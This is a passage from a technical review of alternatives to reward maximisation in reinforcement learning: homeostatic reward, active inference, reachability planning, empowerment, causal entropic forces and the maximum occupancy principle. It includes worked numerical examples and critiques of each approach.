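Penalties work less well when some risk is acceptable. In another example from Massiani and colleagues, the best policy within the permitted risk takes a dangerous action with a probability of 10%. If the penalty is below 10, an optimal agent always takes the action, and if it is above 10, the agent never does. At exactly 10 the agent is indifferent, so it might choose any probability. The courier robot with a limit on its average number of accidents had the same difficulty. Massiani and colleagues also leave open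 whether their guarantee holds when a neural network only approximates the value function, as it does in most modern systems.

These results support the expressive claim, since in a world without chance we can write the goal of staying viable as a reward. But in this case the limits explain the reward better than the reverse, because the designer has to know which states count as failure before she can write the reward, and she can set the penalty to any size above the threshold.

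### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, go further and define reward in terms of the body's needs. They point out that theories of learning can easily become circular, explaining behaviour as reward seeking and then defining reward as whatever animals seek. They avoid this by starting from physiological stability, which we can observe.

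In their theory, an animal's internal state H is a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as temperature and blood sugar. Each has an ideal value, or set point, h*. The drive D measures how far the animal is from its set points:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

For example, let n = 4 and m = 2. An animal that is 6 units short of food and needs nothing else has a drive of 36. Eating 3 units lowers this to 9, which is a reward of 27. The next 3 units bring the animal to its set point, for a reward of 9, and 3 more take it past the set point, for a reward of −9. If the animal is also 6 units short of water, the first 3 units of food are worth about 14. So food is worth more to a hungrier animal, and less to one that has another pressing need. Keramati and Gutkin show that both patterns hold below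 the set points whenever n > m > 1, and that an animal with such a drive will also avoid risk.

This reward is still extrinsic, because it is a fixed function of state and action once the state includes the animal's body. The theory adds a reason for using that particular function, and a researcher can specify the function before watching the animal.

Their main theorem is that maximising the discounted sum of these rewards is the same as minimising the discounted sum of future drives. If Dₜ is the drive at time t, the return is

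(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change its starting drive, D₀, and 1 − γ is positive. The return is therefore highest when the last bracket, the discounted sum of future drives, is lowest.

Discounting is essential here. Suppose the drive is the animal's shortage of energy, which starts at 6. On a direct route the shortage goes from 6 to 3 to 0, and on a longer route it goes from 6 to 9 to 3 to 0. At γ = 0.9 the returns are 5.7 and 4.83, so the animal takes the direct route. At γ = 1 both returns are 6, because the extra loss on the longer route is followed by an equal gain. If a shortage of 10 is fatal, an animal that doesn't discount has no reason to avoid coming within 1 unit of death. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards. But discounting is needed here only because reward is defined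 as a *change* in drive. If the reward at each step were minus the current drive, the routes would total −3 and −12 without discounting, and the animal would still take the direct one.

The theorem also means that we can't tell from an animal's choices whether it is seeking reward or stability, because the same policy is best for both. Experiments on thirst provide some evidence about the mechanism. In one that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then stopped the green key from working and added a yellow one. When the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, the animals soon switched to it and pecked until they had drunk enough. When it delivered the same amount straight into the stomach, they never switched, although the water would have met their need.

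Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how much an outcome will reduce the drive, and learns from this estimate. This would also explain why animals like saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy. If they are right, the signal an animal learns from is only a forecast of what its body needs, and the animal will work for that signal even when the forecast is wrong. That supports the mechanistic claim that something inside the animal represents reward, even if the body's needs explain why the animal has this reward and not another.

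The theory can also explain why animals act before they are in need. Alcohol lowers body temperature. When experimenters gave animals alcohol after the same signal every day, the fall in temperature disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents with Keramati and Gutkin's reward learned the same response, because warming up in advance kept them closer to their set point.

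Overeating is harder to explain. To account for it, Keramati and Gutkin give very tasty food a bonus that doesn't depend on need. Simulated agents then settle above their set point for stored energy, as expected, but the bonus is an ordinary reward that the set point doesn't explain. Keramati and Gutkin also acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover parents who sacrifice themselves for their young, or social rewards and novelty, for which no regulated bodily quantity is known. Researchers have continued to apply the theory to bodily needs, as in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

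### Set points for a career

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, extend the theory to human ambitions. They start from what they call the "reward paradox", which is that nature doesn't give out rewards the way a video game gives out points. An animal that bites into an apple gets a taste, and has to work out for itself what the taste is worth. They propose that people acquire set points for things like money, health and status, and that value is progress towards these set points. A student who decides to become a lawyer, for example, chooses that goal without comparing the total reward of every possible life, and then studies for her exams because they bring her closer to it.

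One study cited for the theory found that New York taxi drivers tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. A driver who wanted to earn as much as possible per hour would have worked longer on those days. In another experiment, people chose lions or elephants for a virtual zoo and were paid according to how many they had of whichever animal was scarcer. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice restored the balance between the two, regardless of the total number of animals. This fits the theory, but the choices themselves are weak evidence for it because the game paid people for balance.

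Juechems and Summerfield also mention birds that take more risks when looking for food at dusk, to get enough energy to survive a cold night. They think set points explain this well, but a simple case suggests otherwise. Suppose a bird has 5 units of energy and needs 10 to survive the night. One place offers a sure 4 units, and another offers 0 or 8 with equal probability. The sure option leaves the bird with 9 units, and it dies. The gamble gives it an even chance of surviving. But if the bird's set point is 10 and its drive is the distance from it, the sure option leaves a drive of 1, while the gamble leaves a drive of 5 or 3, or 4 on average. Squaring the distance makes the gamble look even worse. A bird that minimised its drive at nightfall would therefore choose the sure option and die. We can only get the right answer by treating death as a separate and much larger loss, and then the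 limit explains the bird's behaviour, not the set point.

The theory also has to explain where set points come from. Natural selection can explain the ones for temperature and water, but Juechems and Summerfield say they don't know how people come to have goals such as climbing a mountain. If people choose a goal because they expect it to be rewarding, and reward is progress towards a goal, the theory is circular again.

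A forager whose set point is a full store can leave the food for a while and remain viable, but its drive rises as soon as it leaves. Once it has reached the food, its best policy is to stay there forever. Homeostasis alone therefore doesn't explain why a well-fed animal would explore.

### Active inference

Active inference is an attempt to explain exploration and the satisfaction of needs with a single principle. It grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that living things act to avoid surprise. The surprise of a state is −ln p, where p is the probability of finding that kind of creature in that state. A body temperature of 37°C is common among living people and one of 42°C is very rare, so 42°C is much more surprising. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that their drive and Friston's surprise are the same quantity.

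In active inference, a probability distribution takes the place of a reward function. The states that an agent prefers are those to which the distribution gives a high probability. The agent compares this distribution with what it predicts will happen if it takes a certain course of action. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, write the quantity that it minimises, the expected free energy, as a sum of two terms:

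G(a) = Σₛ P(s|a) ln [ P(s|a) / P(s) ] + Σₛ P(s|a) H(o|s)

Here P(s|a) is the predicted probability of state s after the course of action a, and P(s) is its preferred probability. The first sum, the *risk*, is 0 if predictions match preferences exactly and grows as they diverge. The second sum is the *ambiguity*, in which H(o|s) is the entropy of the agent's observations when the state is s. The lower the total, the more likely the agent is to take that course of action.

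Suppose a forager's preferences give a probability of 0.9 to being fed tonight and 0.1 to being hungry. The table compares the risk of several options with the score they would get from a reward equal to ln P(s):

| Option | Chance of being fed | Expected reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain meal | 100% | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Likely meal | 90% | −0.33 | 0 |
| Uncertain meal | 60% | −0.98 | 0.31 |
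| No meal | 0% | −2.30 | 2.30 |

A reward maximiser would choose the certain meal, whereas an agent that minimises risk would choose the likely meal, because its outcome probabilities match the forager's preferences exactly. In each row, the risk is the negative of the expected reward, minus the entropy of the outcome. Minimising risk therefore means maximising expected reward plus entropy, which acts as a bonus for leaving the outcome open. This bonus is an intrinsic reward because it depends on the transition probabilities. It seems odd that a forager would accept a one in ten chance of going hungry to match a preferred distribution of outcomes, although the effect is small if it prefers being fed strongly enough.

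Ambiguity gives the agent a reason to go where its observations are informative. Suppose two bushes are equally likely to have berries. The forager can see clearly whether the first has any, but leaves obscure the second, so what it sees there is no better than a coin toss. The ambiguity is 0 at the first bush and ln 2, or 0.69, at the second, so the forager goes to the first. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to someone who loses their keys at night and looks first under a street lamp. They point out that engineers usually have to add a separate bonus to make a reward-maximising agent explore, whereas here exploration follows from the same formula as the rest of the agent's behaviour.

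They present the theory as a way of thinking about agency "beyond reward maximisation". Their derivation assumes that agents such as people and animals are large enough to obey classical mechanics, so a sufficiently detailed description of the environment determines how an agent behaves. They show that the behaviour of any such agent can be described as minimising risk and ambiguity.

This result is less surprising than it sounds because of how Da Costa and colleagues define preferences. P(s) is the probability of what will happen given the agent's past. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, notes that in formulations of this kind the preferences come from the same model that the agent uses for prediction, with its actions averaged out. The agent then "prefers" whatever usually happens to it, even if it walks into a wall every morning. Da Costa and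 colleagues also hold that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like some active inference agent. If so, we can't refute active inference by finding an animal that maximises reward. As with reward, the theory makes predictions only if a researcher specifies the preferences before observing the behaviour.

In practice, researchers who build active inference agents specify the agents' preferences, and Kiefer acknowledges that these then work much like a reward function. Active inference differs from ordinary reward maximisation in its terms for information and uncertainty.

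### The dark room

Critics of the free energy principle have long objected that an animal that minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen to it. Because animals don't do this, the critics conclude that animals can't be minimising surprise.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal whose body and brain lead it to expect food, movement and company will find a dark room more and more surprising the longer it stays. In the table above, if staying in the dark room means no meal, its risk is 2.30, compared with 0.31 for going out for an uncertain meal. The forager should go out because the outcome, though harder to predict, is closer to what it prefers.

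The reply works for a hungry animal, but it relies entirely on the preferences. The ambiguity term doesn't help, because in complete darkness the forager sees the same thing whatever is around it, so its observations have no entropy. If we put plenty of food in the room, the forager's risk falls to 0.11 and it has little reason to leave. We could add a preference for light or variety, but then that preference would explain the exploring, and we would again have to explain where the preference came from.

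A researcher can avoid building the answer into an agent's preferences by making them as flat as possible. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), which uses simulations to compare active inference with the theory of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, makes every state equally preferred except those in which the agent has run out of energy. These preferences come close to viability, since they discourage only death. But they don't by themselves make a well-fed agent explore. If each move has a definite result, every living state carries the same risk, and only ambiguity can give the agent a reason to prefer one place to another.

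### Planning by what is reachable

Thomas Ringstrom's *Reward is not Necessary* (2022) describes an agent that plans without adding up rewards. The agent has several internal state-spaces, such as one for energy and one for water, each with its own rules for how it changes. If any of these levels becomes fatal, the agent can never leave that state. Ringstrom replaces the usual Bellman equation with one that calculates where and when the agent will end up if it pursues a goal, such as getting to a pond. The agent can use the time needed to reach the goal to forecast its internal levels. It can then plan a series of goals, starting each from the state where the last one ended.

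Suppose an agent stands on a line with a berry bush two steps to its left and a pond three steps to its right. It has 8 units of energy and 5 of water, and loses 1 of each per step. Reaching the bush refills its energy to 10 and reaching the pond refills its water to 10, even if the last step used up the final unit. If the agent goes to the bush first, it arrives with 3 units of water and the pond is now five steps away, so it dies of thirst. If it goes to the pond first, it arrives with 5 units of energy, which is just enough to reach the bush. It can then go back and forth between the two indefinitely. To find this plan, the agent only has to check which states it can reach alive.

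Ringstrom argues that state-spaces can represent things that a sum of rewards can't. In some video games, for example, a character can carry no more than 999 coins. If each coin is a reward, the total reward keeps rising after the purse is full. A state-space for money can stop at 999, and the agent can plan what to buy based on how many coins it has.

A defender of reward can include the coins, energy and water in the state, and penalise death. The optimal policy will then also go to the pond first, so the example doesn't show that reward is insufficient. Ringstrom's method has the advantage of keeping the parts of the problem separate. If hot weather doubles the agent's water loss, its routes to the bush and the pond are still correct, and it only has to recalculate their effect on its water. An agent that has learned a single value for every combination of position, energy and water would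 have to revise those values.

When several plans would keep the agent alive, neither reachability nor the viability kernel ranks them. Ringstrom therefore adds a "valence function", which scores each plan by how much it increases the agent's empowerment. Empowerment measures how much control the agent's actions give it over its future states. The agent chooses the plan with the largest increase. It needs no reward for food, water or survival, but it does maximise a number. It avoids death because a dead agent has no control over anything.

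## How can an agent's control over its future be measured?

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, the measure that Ringstrom's agent uses to choose between plans. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains the measure's appeal using the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't decide this by imagining their whole lives with and without it. Salge and colleagues suggest that people and animals have a general preference for being prepared, which stands in for reproductive fitness because no animal can calculate its fitness directly.

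### Empowerment as a channel capacity

Engineers rate a communication line by its capacity, the most information that anyone could send through it. Empowerment treats the world as such a line, with the agent's actions going in at one end and its later observations coming out at the other. If an agent in state s takes n actions and then observes the state Sₙ, its n-step empowerment is

Empₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

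Here I is mutual information, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions on action sequences. These distributions are used only to measure the channel, and the agent need not follow them when it acts. Empowerment depends on what the agent could do from a state, whatever it then does.

In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states an agent can reach in n steps. Suppose an agent on a large floor of squares can stay put or move one square north, south, east or west. It has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, but they lead to only 61 squares, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. From a corner it can reach 21 squares, which gives 4.4 bits.

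Redundant actions therefore do not increase empowerment. An agent with a hundred buttons that all ring the same bell has no more empowerment than an agent with one such button. Random noise does not increase it either, as the two coin-tossing buttons in the first section showed.

In the three-door example, the room scores 1 bit for every horizon n. An agent there has 1,024 possible ten-step action sequences, but each ends in one of the room's two cells. The locked cell and the exit both score 0, because each leaves only one possible future state. So empowerment ranks the room above the locked cell, which neither viability nor a reward for staying alive could do. But it also ranks the locked cell no higher than the exit, and Salge and colleagues accept that, by this measure, having no empowerment is equivalent to being dead. Empowerment also gives an agent in the room no reason to move about,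 since both of the room's cells score 1 bit.

The agent has more empowerment in the hallway than anywhere behind the doors. From there it can reach four states in two steps (the exit, the locked cell and either cell of the room), which gives it 2 bits. If it can also wait in the hallway, it can reach five states and has 2.3 bits. An agent that maximises two-step empowerment will then wait forever, because it gains nothing from using its options. The exit is one of the five states, so the ability to die adds as much to the total as the ability to reach a particular cell.

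### What the agent can observe and when

Empowerment depends on the agent's senses as well as its actions. If the agent in the room can't tell the two cells apart, its empowerment there falls to 0.

Knowing the circumstances can also increase an agent's control over its future. Suppose someone rewires a light switch at random each morning, so that "up" is equally likely to turn the light on or off. An agent that doesn't know today's wiring has 0 bits of control over the light, while one that does has 1 bit. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) set up a similar case with a robot dog that tilted its head up and down while an infrared sensor in the head measured the distance to whatever was ahead. They sometimes put a book in front of the robot, which changed how its head movements affected the sensor reading. Knowing whether the book was there therefore raised the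 robot's empowerment.

Empowerment also depends on whether the agent can see where it is between actions. Suppose each move in the room puts the agent in the wrong cell 10% of the time. Its one-step empowerment is then 0.53 bits. If it has to choose two actions in advance, it ends up in the wrong cell 18% of the time, and its empowerment falls to 0.32 bits. If it can see where it is before the second action, it can correct the first mistake, and its empowerment returns to 0.53 bits. Most researchers have nevertheless used the "open-loop" version, with all actions fixed in advance, because it is much easier to calculate.

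### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When actions have uncertain results, we can't simply count the reachable states. The standard method, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972, finds the best probabilities step by step:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each final state is under these probabilities.
3. For each sequence, calculate d, the average of log₂ of how much more likely that sequence makes the final state than it was in step 2.
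4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2ᵈ, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the average of d hardly changes. That average is the empowerment.

Suppose an agent can place a coin heads up, place it tails up or toss it. Heads and tails start out equally likely. Placing the coin makes one of them certain, so d is 1 for each placement. Tossing leaves them equally likely, so its d is 0. Each round therefore doubles the probability of placing the coin relative to tossing it.

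| Round | Place heads | Place tails | Toss | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The estimate approaches 1 bit, exactly what the agent would have without the toss.

The algorithm requires a lot of computation because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. An agent with five actions has nearly 10 million sequences of ten steps. The algorithm also has to repeat the calculation for every state the agent might enter. If states vary continuously, step 3 also involves an integral that a computer can usually only estimate by sampling. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) concludes that the method is unsuitable for a robot that has to decide while it is moving.

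### Balancing a pole without a reward

Klyubin and colleagues tested empowerment on a classic control engineering problem, balancing a pole on a cart. The pole is hinged to the top of the cart, which runs along a level track, and the agent can push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. Engineers usually set the goal of keeping the pole upright, but here the agent chose whichever push led to the state with the higher ten-step empowerment. To calculate this, the researchers simulated all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes from a cluster of 625 slightly different starting states, and sorted the pole's final angle into 101 bins.

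The agent balanced the pole. If the pole leans beyond a critical angle, it falls whatever the agent does, and empowerment drops to 0. Near the vertical, the agent's pushes can still determine where the pole ends up. Empowerment is about 0.07 bits higher when the pole leans to one side while swinging back up than when it is upright, but the agent can't get into such a state by its own pushes.

This experiment required a known model of the cart and angles divided into coarse bins. In 2011 Tobias Jung, Polani and Peter Stone extended empowerment to continuous states and to agents that have to learn what their actions do, estimating it by sampling. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* cites such work as evidence that empowerment can guide an agent in the pole-balancing problem and other continuous settings.

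Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, found a faster method for agents whose actions are weak. A small push has an approximately proportional effect on later states, so they calculate how sensitive the future is to each push and separate the result into independent directions. Empowerment, in nats, is then

C(s) = max ½ Σᵢ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), where the σᵢ add up to P

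Here ρᵢ is how strongly direction i responds, σᵢ is how much effort the agent puts into it, and P is the total effort available. The best division, called "water-filling", puts effort into the most responsive direction first and into the others only as the returns diminish. For example, if two directions have responses of 4 and 1 and P is 1, the best split is 0.875 and 0.125. This gives 0.81 nats, compared with 0.75 for an even split.

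They tested the method on a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The motor had to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. Ordinary reinforcement learning is slow on this problem because any reward for success comes so late. The agent looked only half a second ahead, yet after about 13 seconds it brought the pendulum upright and held it there with very little force. It also balanced a double pendulum that it could move only at the middle joint.

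The formula shows why the agent prefers the upright position. An upright pendulum amplifies a small push, while a hanging one resists it. For a one-metre pendulum, a brief push changes the angle half a second later about 2.3 times as much at the top as at the bottom. Empowerment is therefore high where the agent's actions strongly affect the future. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* also finds that empowerment agents prefer unstable balance points.

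In these experiments, the agent with no goal ends up doing what an engineer would have wanted. Pole balancing is a favourable test because the useful position is also the one where the agent's actions most affect what happens next. In other tasks, the state an engineer wants may offer little control, and Salge and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment is the wrong method for these. A crane operator, for example, needs the load to hang still, whereas an agent that maximised empowerment would swing it into the air if it could.

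### Can empowerment explain food and senses?

The forager from the last section, which lives on a line of squares with food at one end, shows how food could be a means to empowerment. Suppose it can observe only its position and whether it is alive, and always moves to the state with the highest three-step empowerment. On the food, it can reach four squares in three steps, so its empowerment is 2 bits. One square away, with 4 units of energy, it can reach five squares, so its empowerment is 2.3 bits. It therefore leaves the food, unlike a forager that tries to keep its energy at a set point.

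Once the agent is one square away from the food, it may stay there for a few steps, because waiting and returning both score 2 bits. But when it has only 1 unit of energy left, every choice except returning leads to death and a score of 0, so it goes back to eat without needing a reward for food. Oddly, one of the four outcomes that make waiting worth 2 bits is starving to death.

Klyubin and colleagues also used empowerment to design senses. Simulated agents moved around a grid with a signal source at the centre, and an evolutionary algorithm chose where to place up to 20 detectors around each agent. The algorithm favoured layouts with high four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each detector. For agents up to 11 squares from the source, the best layouts were clusters that roughly captured the agent's position relative to the source. At 12 squares or more, the best layouts were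 arcs that captured only the source's direction. Because the experiment selected for empowerment directly, it can show which senses empowerment favours but not whether natural selection favours them too.

Salge and colleagues distinguish a weak hypothesis, that animals without specific goals behave as if they maximised empowerment, from a strong one, that they compute it. These correspond to the descriptive and mechanistic claims about reward. Salge and colleagues say that no conclusive argument yet supports the hypotheses behind empowerment, and they don't propose the strong one for animals. The simulations are mostly evidence that empowerment *can* produce lifelike behaviour.

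Researchers also have to choose the horizon, the sensors and how finely to distinguish states, and these choices can change which behaviour the theory predicts. The two cells of the room, for example, counted as 1 bit of control if the agent could tell them apart and 0 bits otherwise.

### Approximations for larger problems

For agents with cameras or many joints, even listing the possible states is impractical. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes several approximations, including faster searches through trees of possible actions. In 2015, Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende developed a method that needs no model of the environment. Karol Gregor and colleagues proposed two methods for agents that can react between actions.

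A common approach trains a neural network to guess, from the final state, which actions the agent took. If q(a|s) is the probability that the network assigns to the actions, then

I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a|s)

Suppose an agent picks one of eight action sequences at random, so that H(A) is 3 bits. If the network always identifies the sequence with certainty, the right-hand side is 3. If the network can only narrow the sequence down to two equally likely candidates, the average logarithm is −1 and the right-hand side is 2. A poor network therefore underestimates empowerment, and an agent guided by that estimate may avoid places where it has plenty of control because the network hasn't learned to recognise it.

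Another way to simplify the problem is to ignore most of the state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) specifies which parts of the future an agent seeks to control, adds noise to the agent's sensors, and then applies water-filling. Without the noise, the agent could distinguish infinitely many positions and its empowerment would be infinite.

### Causal entropic forces

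Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a similar idea in the language of physics. They imagine a force that pushes a system towards states from which its future could unfold in more varied ways:

F(x) = T ∇S(x), where S(x) = −Σ p(path|x) ln p(path|x)

The sum runs over all the paths the system might follow from x within a fixed time. ∇S(x) is the direction in which this path entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. (Physicists also multiply S by Boltzmann's constant.)

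They gave four demonstrations, all simulations. In the first, a particle in a box moved to the centre. In the second, a pendulum hanging from a sliding pivot swung up and stayed upright. Hewitt (2013) explains in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* that the pendulum has more possible future motions in that position. In the third, a disc used a smaller disc to free another from a tube, which they compared to using a tool. In the fourth, two discs acted together to bring an object within reach. Their abstract describes a "potentially general thermodynamic model of adaptive behavior".

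Kappen (2013) argues in *Comment* that the formula doesn't produce these results. If each step depends only on the present state, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. In the simulations, the random part of each step is equally large everywhere, so every step has the same entropy. Suppose a woman tosses a coin before each of ten steps to decide whether to go left or right. She has 1,024 equally likely paths, and so 10 bits of path entropy, wherever she starts. S(x) is therefore the same at every starting point x, and the force is zero.

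Absorbing walls could change this, but in the paper the particle bounces off the walls, which Kappen says leaves the entropy unchanged. If time is continuous, path entropy becomes infinite, and we can only measure it relative to a reference process, which the paper doesn't specify. Kappen suggests that leaving some variables unobserved might explain the tool and cooperation results, but not the particle or pendulum results.

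One response is to treat all available future paths as equally likely, as *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) does. Path entropy is then the logarithm of the number of paths, and it does vary from place to place. But someone has to decide when two paths are different enough to count separately, much as with choosing the bins for the pole's angle.

Another response is to count only variety that the agent controls. A leaf in a turbulent river has many possible futures but controls none of them. Tiomkin and colleagues include both ideas in one family of measures, in which the agent acts for one period and an observer records its states for a later period. Ordinary empowerment compares a whole sequence of actions with one final state. What they call a "kicked" version of the causal entropic force instead compares a single push with the whole path that follows, and ignores variety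 that the agent doesn't cause. This version also brought their pendulum upright, taking about ten seconds.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis also objected, in the *New Yorker*, to the idea that a single principle could explain intelligent behaviour and revolutionise AI. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, considers the paper itself interesting and soberly presented, and thinks Marcus and Davis were mainly criticising what Wissner-Gross had said elsewhere, especially in a video for his start-up, Entropica.

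Even so, the word "force" is misleading. Having more possible futures at the top doesn't make a real pendulum rise by itself. In the simulations, a computer works out the possible futures and then applies the force. The demonstrations are therefore evidence about a method of planning and don't show that ordinary thermodynamics produces intelligent behaviour.

### Influencing and being influenced

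An agent that only influences the world can't learn from it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines "plasticity" as how much an agent's observations influence its actions, so an agent that always does the same thing has none. The paper measures influence in both directions using directed information, which adds up how much one sequence so far helps to predict the next item in another. Unlike ordinary mutual information, this separates the agent's effect on the world from the world's effect on the agent.

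If we swap the roles of agent and environment, the agent's plasticity becomes the environment's empowerment. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob, in which each player is the other's environment. Alice's empowerment is how much her choices can affect Bob's, and this is also Bob's plasticity. It increases when she has more chips, because she can then make more bets.

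They also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period can't add up to more than a limit set by how much information its actions and observations can carry. Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The lever always works in the room at one end. It never works in the room at the other end, where a hidden coin toss decides whether the light is on.

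Suppose the lever in the middle room works half the time. The mouse then gets the light it wants three times in four, so it has 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits of control per step. The other 0.81 bits come from the coin, and the mouse could respond to them. A mouse that moved to the room with the most control would learn nothing about the coin, even if the coin's bias slowly changed. To adapt to those changes, it would sometimes have to give up control.

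The theorem rules out maximising both quantities at once, but an agent well below the limit can still increase both, as a person does by putting on her glasses and picking up a tool. It can also alternate between learning and control. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has an odd consequence in a world without chance, where every agent has zero plasticity, even one that is learning its way around a maze, because what it observes could not have been different.

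### Giving control to someone else

A robot that helps a person usually has to infer what she wants, which can be hard, as the third section showed. It could instead try to increase her empowerment, so that she can pursue whatever she wants. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues compared this approach with assistants that infer goals, and found that it avoided some failures when the goal was ambiguous or the assistant had the wrong list of possible goals. They also used it to help people control a simulated lander. Because empowerment was too slow to calculate during the task, they used a simpler measure, how much the final state varied after random actions. Noise can raise this measure without giving the person more control.

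In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues replaced this measure with one based on learned representations of which future states tend to follow from a person's actions. Their assistants did better than earlier ones on artificial test problems, and the method worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. More control usually makes the task easier in these settings, so the results don't show what happens when having more control conflicts with completing the task.

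*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures a person's empowerment by averaging over what a robot might do, and lets her respond to events as they happen. Suppose she has one button for tea and one for coffee. If the robot always brings what she asks for, she has 1 bit of control. If it makes a mistake one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits, and if it picks a drink at random, she has none. A robot that always brings the wrong drink also gives her 1 bit, since she can get tea by pressing the button for coffee. If the robot learns that she always wants tea at four o'clock and brings it without being asked, she gets what she wants but has no control over it.

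Empowerment also counts every distinguishable state equally. Suppose the robot can unlock one of two doors for her. The first leads to eight empty, numbered cupboards, and the second leads to a kitchen and a bathroom. The first gives her 3 bits of empowerment and the second gives her 1 bit, so the robot unlocks the first door. To make it choose the second, we would have to give some states more weight than others, and the robot would again need to know what she values.

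## What does an agent do if it maximises its future paths of action?

An agent in the room with two cells has no reason to move between them under empowerment, but it does under the maximum occupancy principle (MOP). MOP is the theory that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues offer in place of reward maximisation, and its final version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2024. The agent "occupies" the space of future paths by varying its behaviour, where a path is a sequence of actions and the states that follow them.

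### What the agent maximises

At each step the agent earns an amount that depends on how improbable the step was. If it takes action a in state s and lands in state s′, it earns

−α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s′|s,a)

The weight α, which must be positive, sets how much the agent values variety in its own actions. The weight β, which is zero or more, sets how much it values unpredictability in what follows them. With α = 1 and β = 0, an action that the agent takes half the time earns ln 2, or 0.69, and an action that it takes one time in a hundred earns 4.6. The agent can't live off rare actions, because once it takes them often they are no longer rare. What it earns on average is the entropy of its choices, so the value of a state is

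V(s) = expected Σₜ γᵗ [ α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ) ]

This is the path entropy. In a terminal state, the agent has only one action, and that action always has the same result, so both entropies stay at 0 and the state has a value of 0. The agent therefore avoids death even though it gets no reward for staying alive.

When every action has only one possible result, the second entropy is 0 and β makes no difference. Otherwise, a positive β makes the agent favour actions with uncertain results. Suppose one action leads to either of two states with equal probability, another leads to a third state, and the future is the same from all three. With α = β = 1, the agent takes the first action two-thirds of the time, so it reaches each of the three states equally often.

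### Why entropy?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive this measure from four conditions on how much "occupancy" an agent gains from a step:

1. The gain depends only on the probability p of the step. Call it C(p).
2. A less probable step brings a larger gain.
3. C(p) is smooth, in the sense that its slope has no sudden jumps.
4. The expected gain from a path of two steps is the expected gain from the first plus the expected gain from the second.

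They prove that the only function that satisfies all four is C(p) = −k ln p, where k is a positive constant. Averaging it over the possible steps gives the entropy.

The fourth condition narrows the choice of function the most. For example, 1 − p satisfies the other three conditions but fails this one. Under it, a fair coin toss has an expected gain of 0.5, so two tosses should have a gain of 1. But each of the four possible sequences of two tosses has a probability of 0.25, and so a gain of 0.75. With −log₂ p, each toss gains 1 bit and each sequence gains 2 bits, as the condition requires.

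The proof starts with a path of two certain steps. The whole path is then certain too, so C(1) = C(1) + C(1), and therefore C(1) = 0. Next, suppose an agent dies on its first step with probability 1 − t, and otherwise goes on to one of n equally likely states. The fourth condition then gives C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n), so multiplying probabilities adds their gains. Logarithms have this property, and smoothness rules out any other function.

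The result also covers discounting. If a path continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise stops, the expected occupancy of the whole path equals the discounted sum of the entropies of its steps. At γ = 0.9, such a path lasts 10 steps on average.

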